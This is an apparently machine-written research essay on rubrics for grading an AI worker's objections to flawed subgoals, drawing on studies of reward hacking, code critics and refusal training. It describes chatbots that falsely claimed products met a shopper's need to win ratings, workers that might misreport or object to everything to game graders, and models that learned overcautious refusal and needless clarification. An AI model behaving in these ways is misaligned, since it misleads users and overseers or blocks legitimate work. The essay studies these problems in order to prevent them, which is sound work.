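A confident message can fool a grader that never sees results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a serious flaw in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's ratings supply the reward. Someone who rates a chatbot right after a conversation has to guess how its advice will turn out, and the chatbot can raise its rating by making that guess too optimistic. They propose simulating what the user does next and the outcome, and showing this to the evaluator before asking for a rating.

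The test of this idea used chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper could not. In one case, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three available had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did, while the one trained with simulated hindsight said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people. True utility was −1 for a purchase that didn't meet the shopper's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at a good price.

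| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is a problem for anyone who grades objections immediately, because the immediate ratings did not show that one chatbot was misleading people. A worker that deletes the old table and reports that nothing else uses it could please a grader in the same way.

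Training helped even with a weak simulator. When a small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, training reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for a much larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings. But the benefit for sycophancy was slight. On a measure of how much a model's answers shift with the user's preferences, where lower is better, the hindsight model scored 0.667, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the original model scored 0.685 before either kind of training.

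Farquhar and colleagues reply that sycophancy is a single-step hack, while they are concerned with the multi-step hacks that hindsight makes possible. They cite their loan experiment as an example. For future superhuman models, they think it is safer to stick to foresight and handle single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight, which aims to help people judge work they couldn't evaluate unaided.

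The disagreement is partly about how far ahead the evaluator should look. In the analysis by Liang and colleagues, an evaluator who sees $N$ steps of what follows can misjudge the difference in value between two conversations by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The limit shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, so more hindsight is always better. In MONA, basing approval on more of the real consequences brings the method closer to ordinary RL, which is worse.

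Both positions make sense given what each group measured. A shopper who needed 8K and got it at a fair price was well served, so looking further ahead gives a more accurate score. The loan experiment rewarded decisions that matched biased data, so looking further ahead rewarded the bias. A software project's final review is probably less trustworthy than the shopper's judgment, because a project can pass review when a month-end billing job is about to fail.

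Liang and colleagues point out that the simulator's prompt can leave out the conversation, so that the chatbot's claims don't affect how the simulator represents the world. A grader of objections could borrow this idea by deleting the table on a copy of the system and running a month of billing, without using anything the worker wrote. The grader would run the same test whether the worker objected or complied, so the result would depend on the subgoal and the worker couldn't influence it. This seems compatible with MONA's reasoning, but neither group tested it.

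### Planting flaws in sound subgoals

A developer can deliberately introduce flaws into sound subgoals rather than search for flawed ones. The developer then has a label for each altered subgoal before the worker sees the task.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, did this with mathematics problems to train models to say when a question has no answer. They started with DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems drawn largely from competitions. They then used OpenAI's o3-mini to make problems unanswerable by deleting key information, making it ambiguous, adding an unrealistic condition, asking about an object the problem never mentions, or removing the question. They called the resulting dataset Synthetic Unanswerable Math.

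Some problems are hard to break subtly. For example, changing the time in a question about the angle between clock hands from 2:15 to 25:15 would introduce an error that any model would spot. Song and colleagues therefore let o3-mini choose the kind of change for each problem, or make none.

Two of the researchers checked 300 random samples from o3-mini and from a second generator, GPT-4o. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's modifications correct, but only 66.78% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's modifications often left the problem answerable or broke it in an obvious way. Even experts found the labels hard to check. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.519, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

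If subgoals behaved like these problems and the better generator planted flaws in 100 of a training set's 1,000 subgoals, about 87 of those flaws would be real. Many of the other 13 subgoals would still be sound, and the grader would reward the worker for objecting to them. With the weaker generator, about 33 of the 100 planted flaws would not be real.

The 900 unmodified subgoals may be a bigger problem. Competition problems have known answers, so the originals are mostly sound. But if 5% of a planner's ordinary subgoals are flawed, the grader will treat 45 flawed subgoals as sound. Training would then teach the worker to comply silently with about a third of the flawed subgoals in the training set. A developer should draw the unmodified subgoals from finished work that someone has checked.

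Planted flaws also need to be where the worker would find real ones. Song and colleagues changed the wording of the question, but the worker in the migration has to find the problem in the code. To imitate that, a developer could take a migration where nothing reads the old table and add a live billing query to the code without changing the instruction. Running billing on a copy of the system would confirm that the flaw is real.

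### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

In some cases software can establish a flaw with a proof. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, look for coding tasks whose written description and tests can't both be satisfied. One AI agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A second agent translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two, and Lean then checks a proof that no program $f$ could satisfy both:

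$$\neg\exists f.\ \mathrm{Spec}(f)\wedge\mathrm{Test}(f)$$

All of this happens before any coding agent starts work, so the label doesn't depend on outcomes. Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 real software tasks to contradict the task descriptions. They then compared SpecGuard with a model judge that read the code and tests and took a majority vote over five opinions. Both methods used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

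| | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts reported | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflicts missed (task declared free of conflict) | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Conflicts left inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard reported slightly fewer conflicts than the judge, but its miss rate was much lower because it usually returned no verdict on tasks the judge wrongly cleared. This is useful for labelling because a developer can leave inconclusive tasks out of the training set. Treating them as conflicts instead would catch about 92% of real conflicts, but would also flag about 24% of sound tasks.

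False alarms matter more when conflicts are rare. If 5% of tasks contained a conflict and these rates held, only a third of SpecGuard's reports would be correct, against 58% of the judge's. A developer who wants reliable examples of flaws would do better to use only the conflicts that come with a proof, which made up 51.1% of the altered tasks. But a proof shows only that the two translations contradict each other. Biyani and Dvijotham inspected 60 of the proved cases and found that 52 translations were faithful to the task, 2 were weak and 6 were spurious.

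SpecGuard also checked 22 conflicts that had arisen naturally in public software projects. It reported nine, eight of them with proofs, cleared one, and left twelve inconclusive.

SpecGuard would not settle the database example because it only handles tasks about which output a program should return for a given input, not side effects such as deleting a table. It would suit a subgoal that asks for customer numbers as text when the tests require integers. The proof wouldn't show whether the instruction or the test was wrong, but an objection would be justified either way because the planner has to change one of them.

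### Scoring an objection by the revision it produces

With a correct label, a grader can tell whether the worker should have objected, but not whether its reason was useful. Critic models, which look for errors in other models' work, can reach correct verdicts without giving useful critiques. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on examples of good critiques, which raised its accuracy at telling right from wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when another model used the critic's feedback to revise its solutions, the success rate rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, or located an error without explaining how to fix it.

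Tang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with two rewards. The critic earned one point for a correct verdict, plus the share of revised solutions that reached the known answer. It could earn the second reward only if the original solution was wrong and it had said so. Rewarding verdicts alone raised the success rate after revision to 18.5%, and further training with both rewards raised it to 21.2%.

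The equivalent for objections would be to let the planner revise the subgoal and then score the revision. The revision results from what the worker wrote, much as the frozen model's loan decision resulted from the summary. This method is safer in mathematics, where each problem has a fixed answer and the critic can gain only by helping the other model reach it. Most subgoals have no fixed answer. If the grader carries out the revised subgoal and rewards the worker when it succeeds, the score depends on outcomes again, and the worker gains from any objection that makes the job easier.

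A developer can supply the fixed answer by planting a flaw. Suppose the original instruction was to delete the old table once billing had moved to the new one, and the developer removed the condition about billing. The grader can check whether the planner's revision restores that condition, without anyone running the migration. As in Tang and colleagues' scheme, the worker should get this reward only when the subgoal was flawed. Otherwise it could get rewarded for objecting to sound subgoals that the planner then improves slightly.

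A good revision doesn't show that the objection caused it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) used a weak model's critiques to train a stronger model. They warn that selecting critiques only by whether the revised answer is correct can retain vague or irrelevant ones, so they also required a separate check to find each critique relevant and useful.

Bad critiques can also make a model's answers worse. On difficult science questions, Jin and colleagues' stronger model got at least one of four attempts right 74.8% of the time without a critique. The figure fell to 68.2% when the researchers gave it bad critiques, where possible choosing ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

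A planner may also notice the missing billing condition just because it rereads the subgoal. The grader could therefore have another copy of the planner reconsider the subgoal without seeing the objection, and reward the worker only for what the objection adds beyond rereading.

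## Writing a rubric that favours neither objection nor acceptance

Planted flaws and tests run on a copy of the system can give the grader reliable labels, but often a grader has to judge an objection mainly by reading it, and will sometimes be wrong. Even a fairly accurate grader can push the worker towards constant objection or constant silence, depending on whether it more often accepts unfounded objections or rejects valid ones.

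### How grader error moves the threshold

Suppose an objection earns 1 point if the grader calls it valid and loses 1 point if not, while compliance earns 0. The grader accepts a share $s$ of justified objections and a share $f$ of spurious ones, with $s$ greater than $f$. If the worker puts the probability of a flaw at $p$, the grader will accept its objection with probability $ps+(1-p)f$. Objecting pays when that is more than one half, which rearranges to

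$$p>\frac{0.5-f}{s-f}$$

A perfect grader, with $s=1$ and $f=0$, produces a threshold of 50%. The table shows four imperfect graders. The last two columns assume the earlier 5% base rate and $d'$ of 1.5.

| Grader | $s$ | $f$ | Objection threshold | Share of subgoals objected to | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs equally in both directions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.9% | 11% |
| Accepts many spurious objections | 0.9 | 0.4 | 20% | 5.4% | 39% |
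| Rejects many justified objections | 0.6 | 0.1 | 80% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Accepts more than half of spurious objections | 0.9 | above 0.5 | none | 100% | 100% |

The first grader's errors cancel out, so the threshold is the same as with a perfect grader. With the last grader, the worker scores highest by objecting every time, even though that grader may still tell justified objections from spurious ones much better than chance. When $s$ is below one half, an objection loses points on average even if the worker is certain of a flaw, so the worker should never object.

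Rewards of plus and minus one aim at a 50% threshold, but the migration called for 3.3%. A developer can lower the threshold by making a rejected objection lose less than an accepted one gains. If acceptance earns $a$ points and rejection loses $b$, then $q=b/(a+b)$ replaces one half in the formula:

$$p>\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With a perfect grader, the threshold is $q$. An imperfect grader makes constant objection worthwhile once $f$ exceeds $q$, so a low threshold leaves little room for grading errors. In the migration, constant objection becomes worthwhile if the grader accepts slightly more than one spurious objection in thirty. If Biyani and Dvijotham's two methods graded objections with the error rates they had on coding tasks, the model judge would lower the threshold from 3.3% to 1.8%, and SpecGuard, with its 6% false alarm rate, would make constant objection worthwhile.

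A developer who knows the grader's error rates can raise $q$ to compensate. For a grader with $s=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, a $q$ of 12.7% restores the 3.3% threshold. But if $f$ is really 13%, the rubric again rewards constant objection, so reducing the grader's errors is safer than raising $q$ to correct for them.

### Credit for identifying risks

A rubric can raise $f$ by giving a point to any objection that "identifies a relevant risk". Deleting a table always carries some risk, so nearly every objection to the migration would qualify, including those made after billing had moved to the new table.

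Early work on code critics shows how such a rule could go wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what each bug was. They then compared critiques of the altered code, rating each on whether it caught the inserted bug, missed a severe problem, or contained a nitpick or a fake problem, and on how good it was overall. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ranking, and trained CriticGPT against that model.

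CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did when they reviewed code themselves, but it also nitpicked and invented bugs much more often. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug and also more likely to include a spurious complaint. A rubric that counted only the bugs caught would have rewarded long lists of doubtful claims.

McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. They generated 28 critiques of each piece of code and selected the one with the highest value of

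$$R+\lambda n$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique complains about, and $\lambda$ sets how much each extra complaint counts. A higher $\lambda$ gave more comprehensive critiques with more spurious claims. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training other models.

OpenAI later settled on a balance for a different purpose. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer in Codex, the company's coding product. They write that CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment, and that they put precision ahead of catching every bug because people bypass a noisy reviewer. They want each finding to be worth more than the trouble it causes:

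$$P\,S-V-(1-P)\,A>0$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the finding is correct, $S$ is what a correct finding saves, $V$ is the time a person spends checking it, and $A$ is the further damage from a false alarm. This rearranges to $P>(V+A)/(S+A)$, which is the objection threshold from the migration in different symbols. If a false alarm wastes only the 10 minutes of checking, the threshold is again 3.3%. Preferring high precision makes sense only if $A$ is large, as it is when false alarms make people stop reading.

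Trębacz and colleagues also found that giving the reviewer access to the whole repository and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. Changing a rubric can't do both, because a rubric mostly sets the trade-off between the two errors. By late 2025, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That figure is only a rough guide to precision, since an author may act on a needless comment or ignore a correct one.

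The deployed reviewer's instructions are narrower than "identify risks". According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, the reviewer comments there only on the two most serious levels of issue. Teams can add their own rules, and Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives the example of a rule against renames that would break another service. Such a rename is much the same mistake as deleting a table that billing still reads.

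Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI consider it acceptable for the automated checks that train a code-writing model to raise more false alarms, because catching as many errors as possible matters more during training. They warn, however, that a model which optimises too hard against such checks may learn to produce overly cautious output. The risk is more direct for a worker that can object, because an over-sensitive grader of subgoals has a high $f$ and so rewards needless objection.

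### Reasons that sound right

A worker might object that "downstream consumers may hold undeclared dependencies on the legacy schema". The objection sounds informed, and the grader can't refute it without searching every service in the company. A grader short of time will probably accept it.

Human graders struggle with such claims too. In the CriticGPT study, raters agreed fairly well on whether a critique had caught a particular bug when they had a description of that bug. They agreed less on whether a critique contained nitpicks, and often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. They agreed more on overall quality when the code contained an inserted bug with a written description. Critics trained only on unmodified code, which had no such descriptions, performed much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because the ratings were less consistent.

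A critique can also change how a rater judges an answer. The researchers ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless and showed its critiques to other contractors. In 24% of the cases where CriticGPT had identified a problem, the contractors agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Many of the extra problems were probably real, especially since CriticGPT had selected the answers for review. But these answers had no known bugs to check against, so we can't tell from the figures how often the critiques persuaded raters of errors that didn't exist.

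### Model graders that find fault in correct work

A model grader asked whether a subgoal has a problem may find one that isn't there. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured this tendency on code. They took more than 700 programming tasks from three standard collections and paired each with a correct program and a buggy one. Without running the programs, five models judged whether each one met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

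The results below are for the HumanEval collection.

| Model | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Buggy programs accepted: verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
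| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

Every model rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest. GPT-4o rejected 77 more correct programs and caught 4 more buggy ones. On MBPP, another collection, four of the five models rejected more than half of the correct programs when the prompt asked for a fix.

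If a grader judged subgoals as GPT-4o judged these programs, and accepted an objection whenever it saw a flaw, the formula would give a threshold of 33% with the shortest prompt. With the longest prompt, $f$ would be 73% and a worker would gain by always objecting. Applying results about code to subgoals is an inference, and these models are well behind today's best, so the exact rates are out of date. Some of the rejected programs may also have followed a reasonable reading of an ambiguous requirement that differed from the reviewer's.

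The invented reasons would have been hard to dismiss at a glance. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example that could test the claim. Another 14.1% added a requirement that the task did not contain, 13.2% claimed a boundary mistake, such as "less than" where "less than or equal to" belonged, and 11.7% misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so a rubric that only forbids nitpicks would not prevent most of these false objections.

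Running the code helped much more. When a model rejected a program and offered a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the original tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written from the requirement. They overturned the rejection if both versions passed and behaved alike, since the fix was then unnecessary, or if the original passed and the fix failed. They upheld it if the original failed and the fix passed. If both failed, the model got up to two more attempts. Averaged over the five models, this cut the share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. In some cases it also let through slightly more of the buggy programs, because weak tests can miss a bug.

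In the migration, an objection implies that the fix is to keep the old table, so the grader could repeat its month-long billing test on a copy that still has the table and compare the results.

A harsh grader can favour either objection or acceptance, depending on what it grades. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) compared six open models with teaching assistants who marked 92 students' software diagrams against a 40-item rubric. Most of the models marked more harshly than the assistants. Qwen3-80B marked lower than the assistants 5.6 times as often as it marked higher, while Gemma3-27B was nearly balanced overall but too lenient on some of the hardest items. If a harsh model grades the subgoal, it finds too many flaws and raises $f$. If it grades the objection as a piece of writing, it finds gaps in good arguments and lowers $s$. A developer therefore needs to measure both rates for each grader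 and each prompt.

Asking for explanations improved the marking of the diagrams but made GPT-4o reject more correct code. One possible reason is that the marking rubric listed 40 specific things to look for, such as a particular class or link, while the code reviewers had to decide for themselves what might be wrong.

### Scores that reward silence

Graders can also remove the incentive to raise justified objections. The most obvious case is a planner who grades objections to their own subgoals and dislikes being contradicted. Suppose such a planner would otherwise have $s=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, but rejects a random third of the objections they would have accepted. Then $s$ falls to 0.6 and $f$ to about 0.07, and the threshold rises from 50% to 81%. If the planner rejects half of them, $s$ falls to 0.45 and the worker should never object.

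*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces a similar preference to ordinary chatbot training, in which people tend to rate confident answers that complete the task above hedged ones. The research it cites is about chatbot answers, so we can only infer that planners would mark down objections to their own instructions. Having someone other than the planner do the grading would be a simple precaution.

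Their main concern is that scores for completing tasks create "compliance bias", their term for the incentive to proceed when an agent lacks the information, evidence or permission to do so safely. If a finished task earns 1 point and a pause earns nothing, an agent maximises its expected score by proceeding whenever it has any chance of success. A migration worker that is 90% sure billing still reads the old table would expect 0.1 points from deleting it and none from objecting. If the test checks only whether the old table is gone, deleting it would always earn the full point.

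Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give examples from several well-known tests of AI agents:

- In the database part of AgentBench, the grader compares the final state of a table with the expected one. An agent that guesses a missing record number correctly scores the same as one that verified it.
- WebArena compares the final state of a website with the expected result and limits the number of steps. An agent that spends steps on checking may run out of them and get no credit.
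- GAIA scores only the final answer, so checking earns nothing unless it changes that answer.
- The developers of HAL, an evaluation project, observed that existing graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

These examples show what the scoring rules reward, but not how much of any agent's behaviour the rules caused, because developers may use such tests only to compare finished models. The argument applies more directly when the same kind of score is used in training. A short-horizon worker could easily be trained this way, with a point for each subgoal marked complete.

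Completion scores can reward inaction too. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that an agent that always returned an empty response scored 38% on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and beat GPT-4o. The grader checked for a match with the expected result, and doing nothing sometimes produced one. Adding a point for every pause would similarly reward a worker that objects to everything.

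They propose instead to credit a pause only when it was needed and to record separately whether the agent named the unmet condition, and they try this out on 144 simulated scenarios. For the migration, "I can't confirm that billing has stopped reading this table" would count as naming the condition, but "this seems risky" would not. However, an invented reason would also count, because the measure only checks that a reason is present.

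### What AskBench's reward table favours

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, published the full set of rewards they used to train a model to ask for clarification. They took questions, mostly in mathematics and medicine, and removed details needed for the answer. Each question came with a list of the missing items. A judge model read each turn of the conversation, decided whether the trained model had asked or answered, and applied these rewards:

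| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last turn | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| | Asks, but about none of the missing items | −0.8 |
| | Asks about some of the missing items | +0.8 |
| | Asks about all of them | +1.0 |
| Last turn | Answers correctly | +1.0 |
| | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| | Is still asking | −2.0 |

The penalty of 2.0 for answering early applies even if the answer is right, and it is so large that asking is always better before the last turn. Even a pointless question followed by a wrong answer totals −1.8, which is better than the score for an immediate answer.

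The penalty of 0.8 should discourage needless requests for clarification, but it can't do so alone. If a question is already complete, asking for clarification scores −0.8 while a correct immediate answer scores −2.0, so the model scores higher by asking for something it doesn't need.

A question about only one of four missing items still earns 80% of the maximum score, and irrelevant items carry no deduction. The safest question is therefore a long list that probably includes something from the judge's rubric. If objections were scored this way, a worker could list ten possible problems with the migration and earn the full 1.0 as long as the list included the only real one.

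The last-turn rewards depend on whether the answer is correct, and they push the model to stop asking eventually. But a worker that objects once, before starting, would face only the rewards in the earlier part of the table.

The published table therefore favours asking at every opportunity. This did no harm in training because every training question had something missing. On test questions of the same kind, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, and the share of answers given only after the model had resolved every missing item rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. The model asked a redundant question in 3.0% of cases, up from 0.3%.

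The drawback appeared on IN3, a set of tasks for digital assistants that includes both vague and clear requests. The trained model asked about 94.1% of the vague tasks, up from 64.7% before training, but went straight ahead on only 62.5% of the clear ones, down from 100%. A second model, which Zhao and colleagues trained to correct false claims in the user's question, went straight ahead on 50% of the clear tasks. Correcting a false claim is closer to objecting than asking for clarification is, since the model has to contradict the user. The published rates for clear tasks are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been only eight such tasks, and the size of the drop is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues describe the drop as a more conservative bias that developers can tune.

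As well as adding complete questions to the training set, the table needs to include a reward for going ahead when nothing is missing. Otherwise, an immediate answer to a complete question would still lose points. If that reward were 1 point and the other values stayed the same, a model that could ask about everything missing would gain by asking when the probability that something was missing exceeded 1.8/4.8, or about 38%.

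Another concern with on-the-spot grading is that judges may disagree. Zhao and colleagues had three judge models score the same 50 conversations. Each pair of judges agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 96% to 98% of cases, but gave the same score to earlier turns in only 60% to 80%. Grading an objection is more like scoring an earlier turn than checking a final answer.

### A model rubric for the migration

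The rubric below is for the worker that has found a billing query which may still read the old table.

1. Before reading the worker's response, establish whether any billing job still reads the old table. Use the label if the flaw was planted. Otherwise, run a month of billing on a copy of the system without the table. If the answer remains unclear, leave the case out of training.
2. Count an objection as specific only if it names the file and line of the query and states what would fail after the deletion.
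3. If the subgoal is flawed, check that the objection names the actual problem. If it names a different one, count it as vague.
4. Judge only the first reason. Give no credit for length, tone or additional risks.
5. Deduct points as follows.

| Worker's response | Billing still reads the old table | Billing no longer reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects with a specific reason | 1 | 1 |
| Objects with a vague reason | 16 | 1 |
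| Deletes the table without objecting | 30 | 0 |

Each point stands for 10 minutes lost, based on the earlier time estimates. The 16 points are based on the assumption that a planner who receives a vague warning spends 10 minutes looking and misses the query half the time, which leads to a 300-minute repair. A worker with a specific reason should object when the chance of a flaw is above 3.3%, and one with only a vague suspicion should object when it is above 6.7%. Because these thresholds are low, the labels have to be very accurate. If the first step wrongly marks more than one in thirty sound subgoals as flawed, the worker does best by always objecting.

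The first line has the best support. Raters in the CriticGPT study agreed more when they had a known bug to refer to, and running the code removed most of the wrongful rejections in Jin and Chen's experiment on HumanEval. Neither study tested the instruction to settle the facts before reading the response. It is included because a grader who has already settled the facts can't be swayed by a fluent objection and will hold compliance to the same standard.

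The demand for a file and line follows current practice. In its published review prompt for Codex, OpenAI (2025) asks for the affected file and line range, and for issues that the code's author can act on. Jin and Chen recommend that a reviewer cite the exact requirement and give an input that would expose the failure, but they did not test this. Feng and colleagues found that requests to an orchestrator worked less well without supporting evidence, which also supports asking for evidence.

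The rubric needs to check the reason against the real flaw because code reviewers, like Tang and colleagues' mathematics critic, can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. When Jin and Chen's reviewers rightly rejected a buggy program, their explanations matched the recorded symptom at least 91% of the time for every model and collection, but matched the type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time. A planner given the wrong diagnosis may fix the wrong thing and then order the deletion again.

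The rubric counts only the first reason because of the CriticGPT finding that longer lists catch more bugs but also contain more false ones. The drawback is that a worker that puts the real problem second is treated as if it had been vague.

The deductions for compliance have the least direct support. The AskBench results are consistent with a model becoming too hesitant when training never rewards it for going ahead, but Zhao and colleagues did not train a second model with that reward added. The point values come from invented repair times, which a developer would have to replace with figures from real migrations.

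## Choosing how many flawed subgoals to train on

A developer with a good rubric still has to decide how many training subgoals should contain flaws. This choice affects the worker even if the grader never makes a mistake, because the worker learns from the mix how often planners get things wrong.

### The training mix as a belief about the planner

If every migration in training is sound, an objection always loses a point under the rubric above and a deletion never does, so the worker learns to delete the old table whatever it finds in the billing code. If half the migrations are flawed, a stray billing query is much more likely to indicate a flawed migration, and the worker learns to object on weaker evidence. The worker scores highest by acting as if it knew what share of subgoals is flawed, even though nobody tells it.

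The share of flawed subgoals in training replaces the base rate, $\pi$, in the earlier formula for the cut-off. The table shows what happens if a worker still assumes that share in a project where 5% of subgoals are flawed, given the costs of the migration and a $d'$ of 1.5.

| Flawed share in training | Share of subgoals objected to | Hit rate | Average loss per subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 8.7 minutes |
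| 5% | 35% | 85% | 5.7 minutes |
| 10% | 53% | 94% | 6.3 minutes |
| 30% | 83% | 99% | 8.4 minutes |
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% | 9.4 minutes |

A worker that objected to every subgoal would lose 10 minutes on each one, so training on an even mix of flawed and sound subgoals makes this worker almost useless as a filter. Getting the share of flawed subgoals wrong by a factor of two does little harm.

Some evidence suggests that models carry such habits into new work. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a model trained by RL with a judge kept its learned rate of answering on new questions and still refused the same types of question, but picked up almost none of the judge's knowledge of which answers are right. Those habits came from the judge's scores, so applying the finding to the training mix is an inference. In both cases, though, the model learns a general rate from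 what earned reward.

In the finding about kinds of question, twelve rejected answers could be enough for the model to give up a whole category. Similarly, if most of the flaws a developer plants involve deleting something, the worker may learn to object to deletions in general. A sensible precaution is to pair each flawed subgoal with a sound one of the same kind, such as the same migration with the billing query removed.

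### Training on 0 to 50% unanswerable problems

Song and colleagues ran the fullest test of the training mix. They made competition mathematics problems unanswerable and trained four small open models to refuse them: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the 40,007 training problems with unanswerable versions. Every problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

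A model received a reward of 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else.

Training on answerable problems alone made the models refuse less often. On 600 unanswerable word problems from a benchmark called UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards. This training encourages the drop because "I don't know" is never rewarded when every problem has an answer.

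| Model | UMWP refusals, 0% mix | UMWP refusals, 10% mix | Average accuracy on answerable problems as the mix rose to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | fell from about 55% to 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | stayed between 50% and 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | fell from about 36% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | fell from about 49% to 43% |

A 1% mix, or about 400 problems, made little difference to any of the models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely changed with the 10% mix either, but with the 30% mix it refused about 90% of unanswerable problems, averaged over three benchmarks. The two instruction-tuned models often learned to refuse within 50 training steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150.

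The 10% mix lowered accuracy on answerable problems by five percentage points or less in most cases, but three models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

The larger losses at 50% have two possible causes. Song and colleagues replaced answerable problems with unanswerable ones, so the 50% mix halved ordinary practice. The models may also have started refusing problems they could have solved, which would lower accuracy because refusals counted as failures to answer. Only the second cause would resemble a rise in spurious objections, and we can't tell the two apart from the accuracy figures.

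Training on the 10% mix also increased refusals outside mathematics. On SelfAware, a set of factual questions with no answer, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 94%. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but their tests can't distinguish this from refusing every factual question, because all the answerable questions were mathematical.

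### When refusing pays

The reward also determines how sure a model should be before it refuses. Let $u$ be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and $c$ the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. Refusing earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)c$, so refusing pays when

$$u>(1-u)c$$

The model should refuse when the probability that a problem is unanswerable, $u$, is higher than the probability that the model will answer it correctly. This happens when $u>c/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the probability that the model would solve the problem if it were answerable. The threshold is 50% for a problem the model would certainly solve and 20% for one it would solve a quarter of the time, which is roughly how these models did on Olympiad problems.

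The threshold therefore falls as problems get harder, regardless of how much harm each kind of error does. A worker with the same reward would object to difficult subgoals partly because it expected to fail at them. The rubric for the migration avoids this by scoring the decision to go ahead separately from the quality of the work.

To see the effect of the mix, write $L$ for how many times likelier the evidence is to come from an unanswerable problem than from an answerable one. If a share $\pi$ of the training problems is unanswerable, Bayes' rule turns the condition into

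$$L>\frac{c\,(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

For a problem the model would solve half the time, the model should refuse only if $L$ exceeds about 50 when 1% of the training problems are flawed, or 4.5 when 10% are. At 30%, almost any sign of a defect is enough to justify refusing. At 50%, the threshold falls to 0.5, so the model should refuse even when the evidence mildly suggests that the problem is fine. At that proportion, a model that couldn't tell flawed problems from sound ones would earn an average of 0.5 by refusing everything and 0.25 by answering everything.

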